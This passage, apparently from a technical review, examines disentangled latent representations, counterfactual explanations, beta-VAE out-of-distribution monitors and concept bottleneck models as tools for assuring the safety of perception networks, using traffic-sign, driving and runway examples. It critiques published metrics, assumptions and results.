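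The orthogonality assumption is doubtful for road scenes because rain and nightfall both darken much of the same picture, so their changes to the pixels overlap. Tonnaer cites another set of sufficient conditions from Horan and colleagues (2021): the factors must be far enough from normally distributed, and small changes in them must preserve distances in the image. An engineer can't confirm either set of conditions just by inspecting the reconstructions.

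A more practical reply is to label a few images. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models and used either 100 or 1,000 labelled images in each experiment. With only 100, they could usually pick out the well-separated models using the MIG and DCI Disentanglement metrics. Selection still worked with coarse labels that had at most five levels per factor, and with labels that each had a 10% chance of being random. It worked less well, but was still useful, when they labelled only two factors.

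Using the labels during training gave better separation than using them only to choose a model. The study recommends labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely. For the sign detector, that might mean marking rain, brightness and distance as low, medium or high in a few hundred frames. But the study's test images were much simpler than road scenes, so its numbers don't show how many labels a driving data set needs.

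### Learning from pairs of images

Pairs of images can also rule out the rotated description. If two images differ only in rain, *r* changes and *d* does not, but *u* and *v* both change. A training method that allows only one latent variable to change between the two images therefore rules out *u* and *v*.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turned this idea into a method that does not need to know which factors changed. For each pair, it

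1. encodes both images and measures how much each latent variable's distribution differs between them;
2. sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference;
3. treats every variable below the threshold as shared, and replaces its two distributions with their average;
4. rebuilds both images from the result.

Because the averaged variables are the same for both images, the decoder has to use the remaining ones to account for whatever changed.

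The study trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. The models trained on pairs consistently separated the factors better. Reconstruction error on the pairs also helped predict which models would do well on later tasks, so a model could be chosen without labels. Separation was best when few factors changed within a pair. Older methods that require a label for the changed factor did worse when other, unlabelled factors had also changed.

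The supporting theorem assumes independent factors, unlimited data and a smooth, reversible process that turns factors into images. It also assumes that, for each factor, it is possible to draw two pairs whose lists of unchanged factors have only that factor in common.

Pairs of successive frames from a car's camera are easy to collect, but they fail this condition. Rain and darkness hardly change in a tenth of a second, so every list that contains rain also contains darkness. Such pairs can separate the weather from a moving sign but not rain from darkness. An engineer would have to add pairs in which only one of the two changes, for example from a fixed camera that films the same street at noon on dry and wet days.

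The kind of pair also affects which guarantee the engineer gets. According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), pairs that share a known factor guarantee *consistency*, meaning that holding a latent variable fixed also holds its factor fixed. Pairs in which only a known factor changes guarantee *restrictiveness*, meaning that changing the latent variable changes no other factor. A rain control for testing a detector needs restrictiveness above all, because otherwise the brightness may change along with the rain.

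### Factors that cause one another

The methods so far mostly treat factors as independent, but one factor can affect another, as when rain wets the road and the wet road reflects headlights. *Causal representation learning* methods try to recover both the factors and the causal relationships between them. They often use data from several environments in which something has altered a factor directly, such as the same roads before and after a city replaces its street lights.

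*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes different degrees of recovery. In the best case, each latent variable matches one factor, except for its order and scale. In a weaker case, the method recovers only blocks of variables, so one block might mix rain with road wetness while another contains the sign's position. These blocks are enough to estimate the position while ignoring the weather, but not to tell whether rain or reflections caused a failure.

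Recent results narrow the gap between this theory and practice, but each has a restriction that matters for road images:

- Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, use factors that somebody can already observe to help identify the others. In a car, a rain sensor might play this role. Their guarantee covers groups of variables and requires an encoder that preserves volume.
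- *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies recovery from few environments and a finite amount of data, but only for linear models. The step from rain to pixels is far from linear.
- *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) tested pairs of rendered images in which some factors of the first image influenced those of the second. Its models recovered most of the causally linked factors. How well they did, and whether they also kept irrelevant factors, depended on the method used to estimate entropy during training.

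### An aircraft on a runway

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) applies learning from pairs to a landing aid. A camera on an aircraft films the runway, and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset, within 10 metres of the centreline, and its yaw, within 15 degrees. Valentin calls these two quantities *content* and everything else that affects the picture, such as the time of day and the choice of runway, *style*. The separated representation is part of the perception network itself, so any finding about the representation applies directly to the network.

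The proposal rests on five assumptions:

1. A small set of meaningful variables, together with some randomness, generates each image.
2. Offset and yaw are numbers that vary independently of each other.
3. Both are independent of the style variables.
4. The training images cover the whole permitted range of offset and yaw, and each is spread evenly over its range.
5. Each image has one correct answer, which rules out a view of two adjacent runways.

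Engineers collect images with known offset and yaw, then form pairs that share one of the two values and differ in everything else. For each pair, the VAE averages the latent variable for the shared value, as in the method for image pairs, except that the engineer specifies which variable is shared.

The latent variable for offset should then follow a standard normal distribution, while the true offsets are evenly spread. Valentin converts one to the other with

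offset = *Φ(z)* × 20 m − 10 m,

where *Φ(z)* is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For *z* = 0.5, *Φ(z)* is 0.69 and the estimated offset is 3.8 metres. The direction may come out reversed, but one extra comparison between two images corrects that.

Valentin describes these predictions as made without numerical labels, which is true of the training objective, but somebody must still know which images share an offset. The conversion also depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If the training images came from ordinary landings, most aircraft would be near the centreline. If their offsets were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 metres, *z* = 0.5 would correspond to a true offset of 1.5 metres, but the formula would still give 3.8 metres.

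### Testing the runway representation

Valentin proposes several tests of whether a trained model has the intended structure. In one, an engineer fits a linear model that predicts the true offset from all the latent content variables, and another that predicts yaw from the same variables. Exactly one variable should have a statistically significant coefficient in each linear model, and it should be a different variable for offset than for yaw.

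Another test checks whether the content variables contain style information. The engineer fits a linear model to each recorded style variable, such as the time of day, and no content variable should help to predict it. The thesis's code for this test has the inequality backwards, so it passes a model only if every content variable does predict the style. Anyone who reuses the code must reverse the comparison.

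Even with the correction, statistical significance is a poor measure of leakage because it also depends on the number of images. A correlation of 0.01 between a content variable and the lighting, which accounts for only 0.01% of the variation, is significant with 100,000 images, while a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6%, is not significant with 50. Testing two content variables against ten style variables at the 5% level also gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. An upper confidence limit on the amount of leakage would be more useful to an assessor than a pass or fail.

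A linear model also misses curved relationships. A latent variable that is high at dawn and dusk but low at noon may have no linear correlation with the time of day. No test of this kind covers a style variable that nobody recorded, such as tyre marks on the tarmac. This limits Valentin's argument that a model is very unlikely to rely on spurious correlations once its content variables contain nothing about style.

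Two other tests don't require style labels. To check smoothness, an engineer varies a latent variable gradually, looks at the decoded images, and encodes them again to see whether this recovers the original value. To check new combinations, the engineer withholds images with a particular pair of factor values, such as a large offset and a large yaw, and retrains the model. Performance on the withheld images should be close to that of a model trained on a random split. Valentin's code repeats this for 20 combinations and allows a 10% drop.

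The thesis gives a design and a test plan for the proposed model but, as Valentin states, no empirical evidence for it. A safety case could therefore cite the thesis for the method but would need its own results.

### When rain comes with darkness

Valentin's assumptions require independent factors. An engineer can arrange this for offset and yaw by choosing where to photograph the runway, but on real roads, rain and darkness often occur together. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) counts two factors as separate if changing one directly would leave the other unchanged, even if a common cause makes them vary together. For example, winter can bring both rain and long nights, but wetting the camera with a garden sprinkler doesn't make it dark outside.

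A beta-VAE's objective works against this kind of separation. Suppose rain and darkness are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. If one latent variable correctly records rain and another correctly records darkness, their total correlation is 0.51, which adds 2.04 to the penalty when *β* = 4. Variables that record the sum and the difference of rain and darkness avoid this penalty because they are uncorrelated. Training may therefore favour one variable for "bad conditions overall" and another for "more rain than usual for this darkness". An engineer who increased the first variable would change both rain and darkness.

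Chen and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem with computer-generated faces. They varied only the direction of the head, in two dimensions, and made some combinations up to four times as common as others. Training could still separate the two factors, but less often than when the combinations were sampled evenly. In driving data the imbalance can be much larger, and some combinations may be missing.

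*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every separation metric it examined fails in at least one common setting. One of them, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each latent variable with a different factor and averages the correlations. If darkness and rain have a correlation of 0.8 and two latent variables both record only darkness, the matched correlations are 1 and 0.8, and the score is 0.90 even though neither variable records rain. The paper found that correlated factors produced falsely high scores of up to 0.97. Another metric, DCI Disentanglement, gave scores that were too low to representations that had separated the factors correctly.

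An engineer can avoid much of this by scoring the representation on images in which rain and darkness vary independently. A simulator can produce these images, but the engineer then needs to check the result on real ones. The most useful real frames are the rare ones with only rain or only darkness, such as heavy rain at noon or dry roads at night. As in Valentin's combination test, the engineer can withhold the rainy noon frames from training and then test the model on them to see whether it can handle rain without darkness or has only learned the two together.

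### Features from inside the network

All these factors describe the images, but a *sparse autoencoder* starts from the detector's activations, the list of numbers that one inner layer computes for an image or part of an image. It rebuilds that list from a set of learned *features*.

A VAE for images has few latent variables, but a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has numbers. It stays readable because only a few features are active for any one input. A common training objective minimises

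squared error in rebuilding the activations + *λ* × sum of the feature strengths.

The second term discourages the rotations that a VAE cannot rule out. If one feature of strength 1 explains an activation, a 45-degree rotation replaces it with two features of strength 0.71, and the sum rises to 1.41. Sparsity is thus another assumption that helps to choose between representations, but it may not produce the factors an engineer has in mind. If the detector treats wet roads at night as a distinct pattern, one feature may represent that pattern, with no separate features for rain and darkness. For someone investigating the detector, that could be more informative than a separate rain variable.

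But the features can change from one training run to the next. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on large vision models could produce sharply different features even with identical set-ups and similar data. Requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations made the features much more stable. Unless the features are stable across runs, an engineer who finds a "wet road" feature can't tell whether it reflects the network or one run of the autoencoder. The same doubt applies to the three AtomEx surrogates for the beagle, since only some of them had a muzzle group.

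Naming the features is a separate difficulty. Researchers usually name a feature by describing what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, the model that Gannamaneni and colleagues used to label pedestrians. The images that activated a sparse feature resembled one another more than those that activated an ordinary unit of the network, which makes sparse features easier to name. Changing a feature's strength also changed the output of a language model that received CLIP's encoding of the image, which is evidence that later processing uses the feature.

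A name based on the images where a variable is highest can still be wrong for the rest. Marconato and colleagues show that separation alone does not guarantee that a person will understand a variable. For example, a variable that is low for dry weather, medium for heavy rain and high for light rain is perfectly separated if it depends only on rain, but an engineer who names it "amount of rain" will misread it. To test the name, the engineer can take new images across the variable's whole range, ask people who have not seen its values to rate the amount of rain in each, and compare the ratings with the values.

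## Explaining a fixed network and flagging unfamiliar scenes with separate factors

An engineer can connect a separated representation to the detector by changing one latent variable, decoding the result into a new image, and checking whether the detector's output changes. Researchers call such images *counterfactuals* because they show how the scene would have looked if one thing had been different. The encoder can also run in the car as a monitor that raises an alarm when a latent variable takes an unusual value and reports the factor linked to that variable. Unlike the counterfactual test, the monitor doesn't run the detector, so engineers need separate evidence to link its alarms to the detector's failures.

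### Finding the variables that change a classifier's output

An ordinary VAE learns whatever helps to rebuild the images, whether or not it matters to the classifier. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, changed the training so that some latent variables must also affect the classifier's output. They divide the variables into causal variables *a* and other variables *b*, and maximise

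*I(a; Y)* + *λ* × realism.

Here *Y* is the class the classifier assigns to a decoded image, and *I(a; Y)* is the mutual information between the causal variables and that class. The realism term is the VAE's usual training objective, which is high when decoded images resemble real ones. The classifier stays fixed, but training requires its class probabilities and their gradients, which describe how each probability responds to small changes in the pixels.

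Suppose a causal variable has two equally likely values, light rain and heavy rain, and the detector reports a stop sign in 90% of the light-rain images and 50% of the heavy-rain ones. The uncertainty about the detector's output is 0.88 bits. Knowing how heavy the rain is reduces it to 0.73 bits on average, so the variable scores 0.15 bits. A variable for the colour of a parked car scores zero because the detector reports a stop sign in 70% of the images whatever the colour.

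Mutual information usually measures only association, but here it measures causal influence. The method sets the latent variables independently of one another and then runs the classifier on the decoded images, so nothing else can influence both the latent variables and the classifier's output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that this causal interpretation depends on the method's model of how the images arise. It also applies only to decoded images.

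To choose the settings, they first train with no causal variables and add ordinary ones until the images stop improving. They then make these variables causal one at a time, each time raising *λ* until the images are about as realistic as before. They stop when the influence on the classifier no longer grows.

For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the method used one causal variable and seven others. Changing the causal variable altered the strokes that make a digit a 3 or an 8, which changed the classifier's output. Changing the other variables altered features such as thickness and slant, which didn't affect the output. For a second classifier, which sorted small pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the method used two causal variables and four others. When the researchers replaced one variable in every test image with a random value, accuracy dropped considerably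 if the variable was causal and hardly at all otherwise.

The objective separates the factors that affect the classifier's output from those that do not, but it may leave several causes mixed together. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that outputs yes only if two conditions hold. With a small *λ*, both causal variables pointed in the same direction, towards images that satisfy both conditions. A larger *λ* made their directions differ. If a detector needs both a red face and white lettering, a small *λ* might therefore produce variables that each change both features, and the engineer could not tell that there are two requirements.

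### Several concepts behind one decision

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by training a generator to produce distinct concepts, without needing concept labels. The generator receives an image, a number identifying a concept and a target confidence, such as 0.8. It must change the image so that the classifier's confidence matches the target, and it must also be able to reverse the change. A second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. A third compares the original image with the changed one and predicts which concept the generator used. If two concepts produce similar changes, this prediction is often wrong. Training penalises the generator for these errors, so it learns to make different changes for different concepts.

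The researchers tested DISSECT on three classifiers whose behaviour they had arranged in advance. One accepted pictures of coloured shapes if the object was red or the floor was cyan. Another identified melanoma in drawings of skin lesions, where surgical markings appeared more often on the malignant ones. The last recognised smiles, but in its training photographs all of the smiling people and none of the others had blond hair or a fringe. The table shows how often a separately trained classifier could tell which concept had changed, for DISSECT and for an earlier method they had extended to produce several concepts.

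| Classifier | DISSECT | Earlier method, extended |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 100% | 30.3% |
| Skin lesions | 74.6% | 0.7% |
| Smiles | 96.1% | 15.2% |

Both DISSECT and the earlier method could change the classifiers' outputs. The correlation between the requested confidence and the actual one was 0.8 to 0.92 for DISSECT and 0.81 to 0.9 for the earlier method. But the earlier method tended to use one way of changing the output for every concept. In the smile test, DISSECT produced one concept that turned hair blond and another that added a fringe. It also found the surgical markings.

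An engineer can use these results as leads to possible faults, but not as a complete list. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that DISSECT is not guaranteed to find every bias, and that some concepts it finds may not mean anything to a person. They also knew which biases to look for in the pictures.

### Newer counterfactuals, including road scenes

Most recent work replaces these generators with diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) require a counterfactual to change the network's output, stay close to the original and look plausible. An *adversarial example*, an image with tiny changes designed to fool a network, easily meets the first two requirements. If a generator learns to use such changes, a person may see a slightly redder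 sign and attribute the new output to the redness, when an invisible pattern in the pixels caused it.

Many diffusion methods steer the image with a classifier that must work on noisy, half-finished images. Oueslati and colleagues instead build a classifier into the generator, with named concepts that a user can switch on or off. A mask confines the changes to the relevant part of the image. The concepts and mask make the edit easier to control, but the built-in classifier is separate from the detector, so the engineer still has to run the detector on the finished image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) deliberately uses an adversarial search and adds causal guidance to keep the changes meaningful.

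*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) also applies counterfactuals, in this case to a planner that chooses a car's path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. An object detector and a vision-language model propose a change that suits the scene, such as adding a pedestrian at a crossing, and an image editor makes the change. The motion and route stay the same. The researchers then use a sparse autoencoder to extract the planner's internal features and compare them before and after the edit.

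Some of the features responded systematically to the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. When Gagvani and colleagues changed individual features directly, the planner's steering and braking also changed steadily, which shows that the planner uses them. But in a test with 9,000 images, three routes and two motion histories, the image accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds or so did not depend on the image. If removing a stop sign hardly changes the path, the planner may be following its recent motion, so the engineer should repeat the test with a different motion history.

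### The regeneration gap and the wrong factor

A counterfactual image can mislead in two ways. The network may respond differently to a regenerated image even when nobody has changed a factor, because the decoder blurs details or adds artefacts. This difference is the *regeneration gap*. A change intended for one factor may also alter another. In an invented example, an engineer raises the rain variable for one frame and sees the detector's confidence in a stop sign fall from 0.92 to 0.45. Two further pictures show how little of the drop comes from rain:

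| Picture given to the detector | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Original frame | 0.92 |
| Regenerated, nothing changed | 0.70 |
| Regenerated, darkened as much as the rain variable darkens it | 0.52 |
| Regenerated, rain variable raised | 0.45 |

Of the total drop of 0.47, regeneration accounts for 0.22, the accidental darkening for 0.18 and the rain for 0.07. The split between rain and darkness can depend on the order of the changes. If the engineer restores the rainy picture's brightness, the confidence might rise to 0.60, which would put the effect of rain at 0.10. Reporting both figures for rain shows how much the two factors interact.

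To measure the regeneration gap over a whole test set, the engineer runs the detector on every original frame and on its unchanged reconstruction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did this for their clothing classifier and reported its accuracy on both sets of images. Accuracy alone can understate the gap, because detections gained in the reconstructions offset detections lost. For example, a detector might find the sign in 950 of 1,000 originals and 900 of 1,000 reconstructions, with 80 signs found only in the originals and 30 only in the reconstructions. Accuracy has then dropped by 5 percentage points, but 11% of the decisions have changed. The engineer should also count distant signs separately, because a VAE tends to lose small objects.

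Comparing the changed picture with the reconstruction, not the original, removes the gap from the baseline. The detector may still respond differently to rain in the two kinds of image, since a blurred sign may disappear sooner in rain than a sharp one. A few pairs of real frames that differ only in rain can test this. If real rain lowers the detector's confidence by 0.03 on average and generated rain lowers it by 0.07, the generated images exaggerate the effect.

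Image editors that leave most of the original pixels unchanged should have a smaller gap, but they need the same control. In the driving experiment, holding the motion and route fixed ensures that any change in the planner comes from the image, but the cause could still be a trace left by the editor rather than the missing stop sign. To check, the engineer can have the editor make an irrelevant change of similar size, such as repainting a parked car, and compare its effect with that of the intended edit.

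The engineer checks whether other factors changed by measuring them in the images, without using the latent variables. Average pixel values give the brightness, and people can rate the rain and mark the sign's position. In *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators inspected every edited driving image because generative editing "can fail silently". They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed, and that the picture looked realistic. Such a review would catch a vanished pedestrian or a moved lane marking, but people cannot see an adversarial pattern. To test for one, the engineer can make the same visible change by another method, such as pasting in a photographed sign, and check whether the detector responds the same way.

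Some designs avoid regenerated images by making the representation part of the network. In *Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024), a steering controller receives a VAE's latent variables directly, so the researchers can change one variable and see the new steering angle. They shift each variable by twice the encoder's standard deviation for that image, so the variables encoded most precisely move the least. *VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) similarly classifies images from separated latent variables and explains a decision by changing one concept after another. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) uses such a design to find shortcuts in medical image classifiers. As with Valentin's landing aid, findings about the representation apply directly to the network, but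 none of these designs can explain a detector that has already been built and approved.

### A monitor that names rain or brightness

These monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. If the monitor also identifies the cause, the car can respond suitably, for example by relying on radar in heavy rain.

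In an early version, Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a separate beta-VAE for each factor on real driving images (*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, 2020). Their traffic and pedestrian monitors used the same data. The familiar images had little traffic and no pedestrians, and the unfamiliar ones had plenty of both, so the test could not show whether either monitor responded to its own factor.

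In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) replaced the separate models with a single beta-VAE. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a neural network called DAVE-II steered a car from camera images. The training set had eight scenes of 750 images each, with rain and brightness settings between 0% and 50%. In one trial with the rain at 60%, the network steered wrongly and the car crashed into a wall.

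The researchers chose *β* and the number of latent variables using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick a promising one to try next. They scored each setting by its mutual information gap (MIG). The search took about 14 hours and found *β* = 1.4 with 30 latent variables. Trying all 360 combinations on a grid took over seven days and gave the same result.

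The best MIG was only 0.0018 out of a maximum of 1. By this measure, the representation barely separates rain from brightness, although the researchers call it "partially disentangled".

To link latent variables to factors, they then took three scenes that differed mainly in rain and three that differed mainly in brightness. For each latent variable and image, they computed the KL divergence from the beta-VAE's objective. They averaged its change from one image to the next within each scene. For each set of three scenes, they then ranked the variables by how much that average varied between scenes.

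Variable 2 ranked first for rain with a score of 0.09, so it became the rain indicator, but it also scored 0.07 for brightness. Variable 25 became the brightness indicator with a score of 0.16, and it scored 0.06 for rain. The method gives higher scores to variables that fluctuate more in some weather than in others, so a variable that recorded the amount of rain perfectly, and stayed constant while the rain did, would score zero.

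**Raising an alarm.** For general detection the monitor uses five variables, including both indicators. It processes each new image in four steps:

1. Average the KL divergences of the five variables.
2. Calculate *p*, the share of 2,000 familiar calibration images with an average at least as high.
3. Combine the last 20 values of *p* into a number *M*, which grows when they stay low: *M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *ε pᵢ*^(*ε*−1) d*ε*.
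4. Add log *M* − 14 to a running total, reset the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raise an alarm when it exceeds 100.

If the last 20 values of *p* are all 0.05, the natural logarithm of *M* is about 16.3. The total then grows by 2.3 per image and passes 100 after 44 images. If they are all 0.01, log *M* is about 39.5 and the total passes 100 after four images. The rain and brightness indicators follow the same procedure, each with a single variable and slightly higher thresholds.

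A single odd image therefore rarely causes an alarm. But the theory behind *M* assumes that the images could have come in any order, which is not true of video. The researchers rely on this holding approximately over a short window and set the thresholds by trial runs, so the method guarantees no limit on false alarms.

### What the monitor detected

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested five 20-second CARLA scenes. No alarm sounded in the familiar scene. When the rain setting rose from 40% to 60%, the general alarm and the rain indicator responded, but the brightness indicator did not. When brightness jumped from 25% to 60%, the brightness indicator responded and the rain indicator did not. When both settings rose, both indicators responded. On a road outside the training set, the general alarm sounded while both indicators correctly stayed below their thresholds, since neither rain nor brightness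 was unusual.

The next table compares the chosen monitor with two alternatives. The F1 score summarises detection in three of the scenes, and the minimum sensitivity is the lower of the sensitivities for the rain and brightness scenes.

| Model | Latent variables used | F1 score | Minimum sensitivity | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1.4, chosen by MIG | 5 of 30 | 97.0% | 96% | 74 ms |
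| *β* = 1.0, chosen by the VAE's training objective | 5 of 30 | 95.8% | 63% | 75 ms |
| *β* = 1.0, chosen by the VAE's training objective | All 30 | 85.9% | 73% | 379 ms |

Selecting a few variables made the monitor faster and improved its F1 score. Raising *β* hardly changed the F1 score but coincided with a large gain in minimum sensitivity. One trained model of each kind is not enough to credit that gain to *β*, because the random starting point can matter as much as the settings.

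The evidence that the monitor can name the cause is weaker than the evidence that it can detect an unfamiliar scene. On the new road, the monitor recognised that neither rain nor brightness was responsible with a reported precision of 46%. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes precision in the usual way but calculates it with the formula for recall. The mix-up affects the minimum sensitivity but not the F1 scores. The researchers also did not test causes that resemble rain or brightness. The monitor can name only those two, so fog or a dirty lens might set off the rain indicator.

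The camera supplied 13 images per second, or one every 77 milliseconds, so a processing time of 74 milliseconds was barely fast enough. On average, the alarm came 12.6 images after the change, or about one second. The simulated car was moving at 0.5 metres per second and covered half a metre in that time. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would have covered more than 13 metres.

To test the method on real photographs, the researchers trained a model on four nuImages scenes that all contained both traffic and pedestrians. The best MIG was 0.0006. The monitor raised no general alarm on 30 images from a similar scene, and it flagged 65 of 70 images in which either traffic or pedestrians were missing. The five it missed were at the start, which is a delay of 2.5 seconds at two images per second. The pedestrian indicator flagged 61 of the 70. It is unclear whether the traffic indicator works, because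 the paper describes the traffic in those 70 images as mostly within the training range in one place and as mostly zero in another.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

In the nuImages test, the monitor flagged a street because it had no pedestrians. Such a street is unfamiliar to the monitor, but a driving network may well handle it more easily than a crowded street. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that out-of-distribution monitors are used because networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data. An alarm is therefore informative, but the network's errors need not begin where the training data end. In CARLA, the training range for rain stopped at 50%, and the network failed in a test at 60%. The paper does not establish whether the network would also have failed at 45%, where the monitor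 should not raise an alarm.

Familiar scenes can also be dangerous. A sticker on a distant stop sign changes a few pixels that the VAE may not encode, so the detector can miss the sign without the monitor raising an alarm. The detector in the driving game often failed on one car model at close range, even though its training images came from the same game.

Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, ran a beta-VAE monitor on a small wheeled robot that had to stop for obstacles in its lane. The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In all five, the camera captured an image before the collision that the monitor scored as unfamiliar, but the score came too late to prevent the collision. The robot steered using hand-written image processing rather than a neural network, so the experiment tests whether the monitor can detect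 a blocked lane in time, but not whether its alarms coincide with a network's errors.

To obtain that evidence, engineers have to run the monitor and the network on the same labelled frames and count four outcomes. With invented numbers for 10,000 frames, the result might be:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 880 | 120 |
| No alarm | 8,820 | 180 |

The network is wrong in 12% of the frames with an alarm and 2% of the others, so the alarm helps predict errors. But it catches only 40% of them, and 88% of the alarms are unnecessary. If a perfect backup took over at every alarm, the error rate would drop from 3% to 1.8%. A safety case needs these figures, and they can't be worked out from a score for detecting unfamiliar images, even a perfect one.

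The backup also needs evidence that it works. In the CARLA tests, an alarm switched control to the simulator's autopilot, which drives using built-in knowledge of the road instead of the camera, so rain cannot make it misread the road. A real car would have to switch to other sensors, which may have problems of their own.

Newer monitors improve on parts of this design. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses features from large, pre-trained vision models to measure how well a new image fits the familiar ones. This produces a single score, so identifying rain as the cause would take a further step, such as a separate monitor for each factor. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods that judge a batch of images with methods that judge each image alone. The batch methods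 can detect a shift well but have to wait for enough images, while the single-image methods respond at once but with only modest accuracy. According to the paper, its tests change several factors at once because they move from one data set to another. An alarm in such a test cannot show that a monitor has identified the right cause. Showing that requires scenes like those in CARLA, where only one factor leaves its familiar range.

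*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes other monitors that use features from the object detector itself. These monitors can respond to patterns in the detector's processing that a separate VAE has no access to. Engineers would still have to count the four outcomes, because an unusual pattern inside the detector does not always lead to an error.

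## Making the decision pass through named concepts

Engineers can build named concepts into the driving network so that its decisions depend on them, whereas a beta-VAE monitor runs beside the network without influencing it. In a *concept bottleneck*, one part of the network scores the image on each concept in a list, and another part makes the decision from those scores alone. For the sign detector, the list might be "red face", "eight corners" and "white lettering".

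### From image to concepts to decision

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the decision as *f(g(x))*, where *g* turns the image *x* into concept scores and *f* turns the scores into a decision. One of their models grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

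- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concept labels, and *f* learns to decide from the true labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores, including their errors.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising the error in the decision plus *λ* times the error in the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
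|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

With any of the three bottlenecks, two images with the same concept scores get the same decision, so a sticker on a stop sign cannot change the detector's decision unless it changes at least one score. If *f* receives only yes-or-no concepts, an engineer can check every possible input, which means 8 combinations for three concepts or 1,024 for ten.

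The guarantee does not cover how *g* computes the scores. *g* is still a large network that takes pixels as input, and the structure does not ensure that the score called "eight corners" depends on corners.

A bottleneck also allows *interventions*, in which a person overwrites a concept score and *f* recalculates the decision. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model whose *λ* was too small, however, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model. It shows how the model uses "bone spur", which may differ from how bone spurs affect a knee.

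Concept bottlenecks can reduce reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues trained models on images that paired each bird species with its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues do not expect the same benefit from an arbitrary list of concepts.

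### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for designs of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If a surrogate matched an opaque model everywhere, Rudin argues, nobody would need the opaque model. Any other surrogate is wrong about the model for some inputs, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Even where the outputs match, the surrogate may rely on different features.

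Rudin also disputes that an interpretable model must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful, such as age or number of previous convictions, simple models often do as well as complex ones. Many different models can perform about equally well on the same task, which is called the Rashomon effect, and one of them may be interpretable. Rudin concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

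Rudin's rule requires choosing the interpretable model only if it performs "equally well", so it does not require choosing an interpretable detector that misses more pedestrians. In perception, that condition may not hold. The bottlenecks matched the ordinary network on the knee task but not on the bird task, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts that distinguish a pedestrian from everything else on a road.

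A bottleneck also leaves most of the model opaque. It makes the step from "red face and eight corners" to "stop sign" readable, but engineers could have written that step by hand. A neural network still handles the harder step, from pixels to "eight corners".

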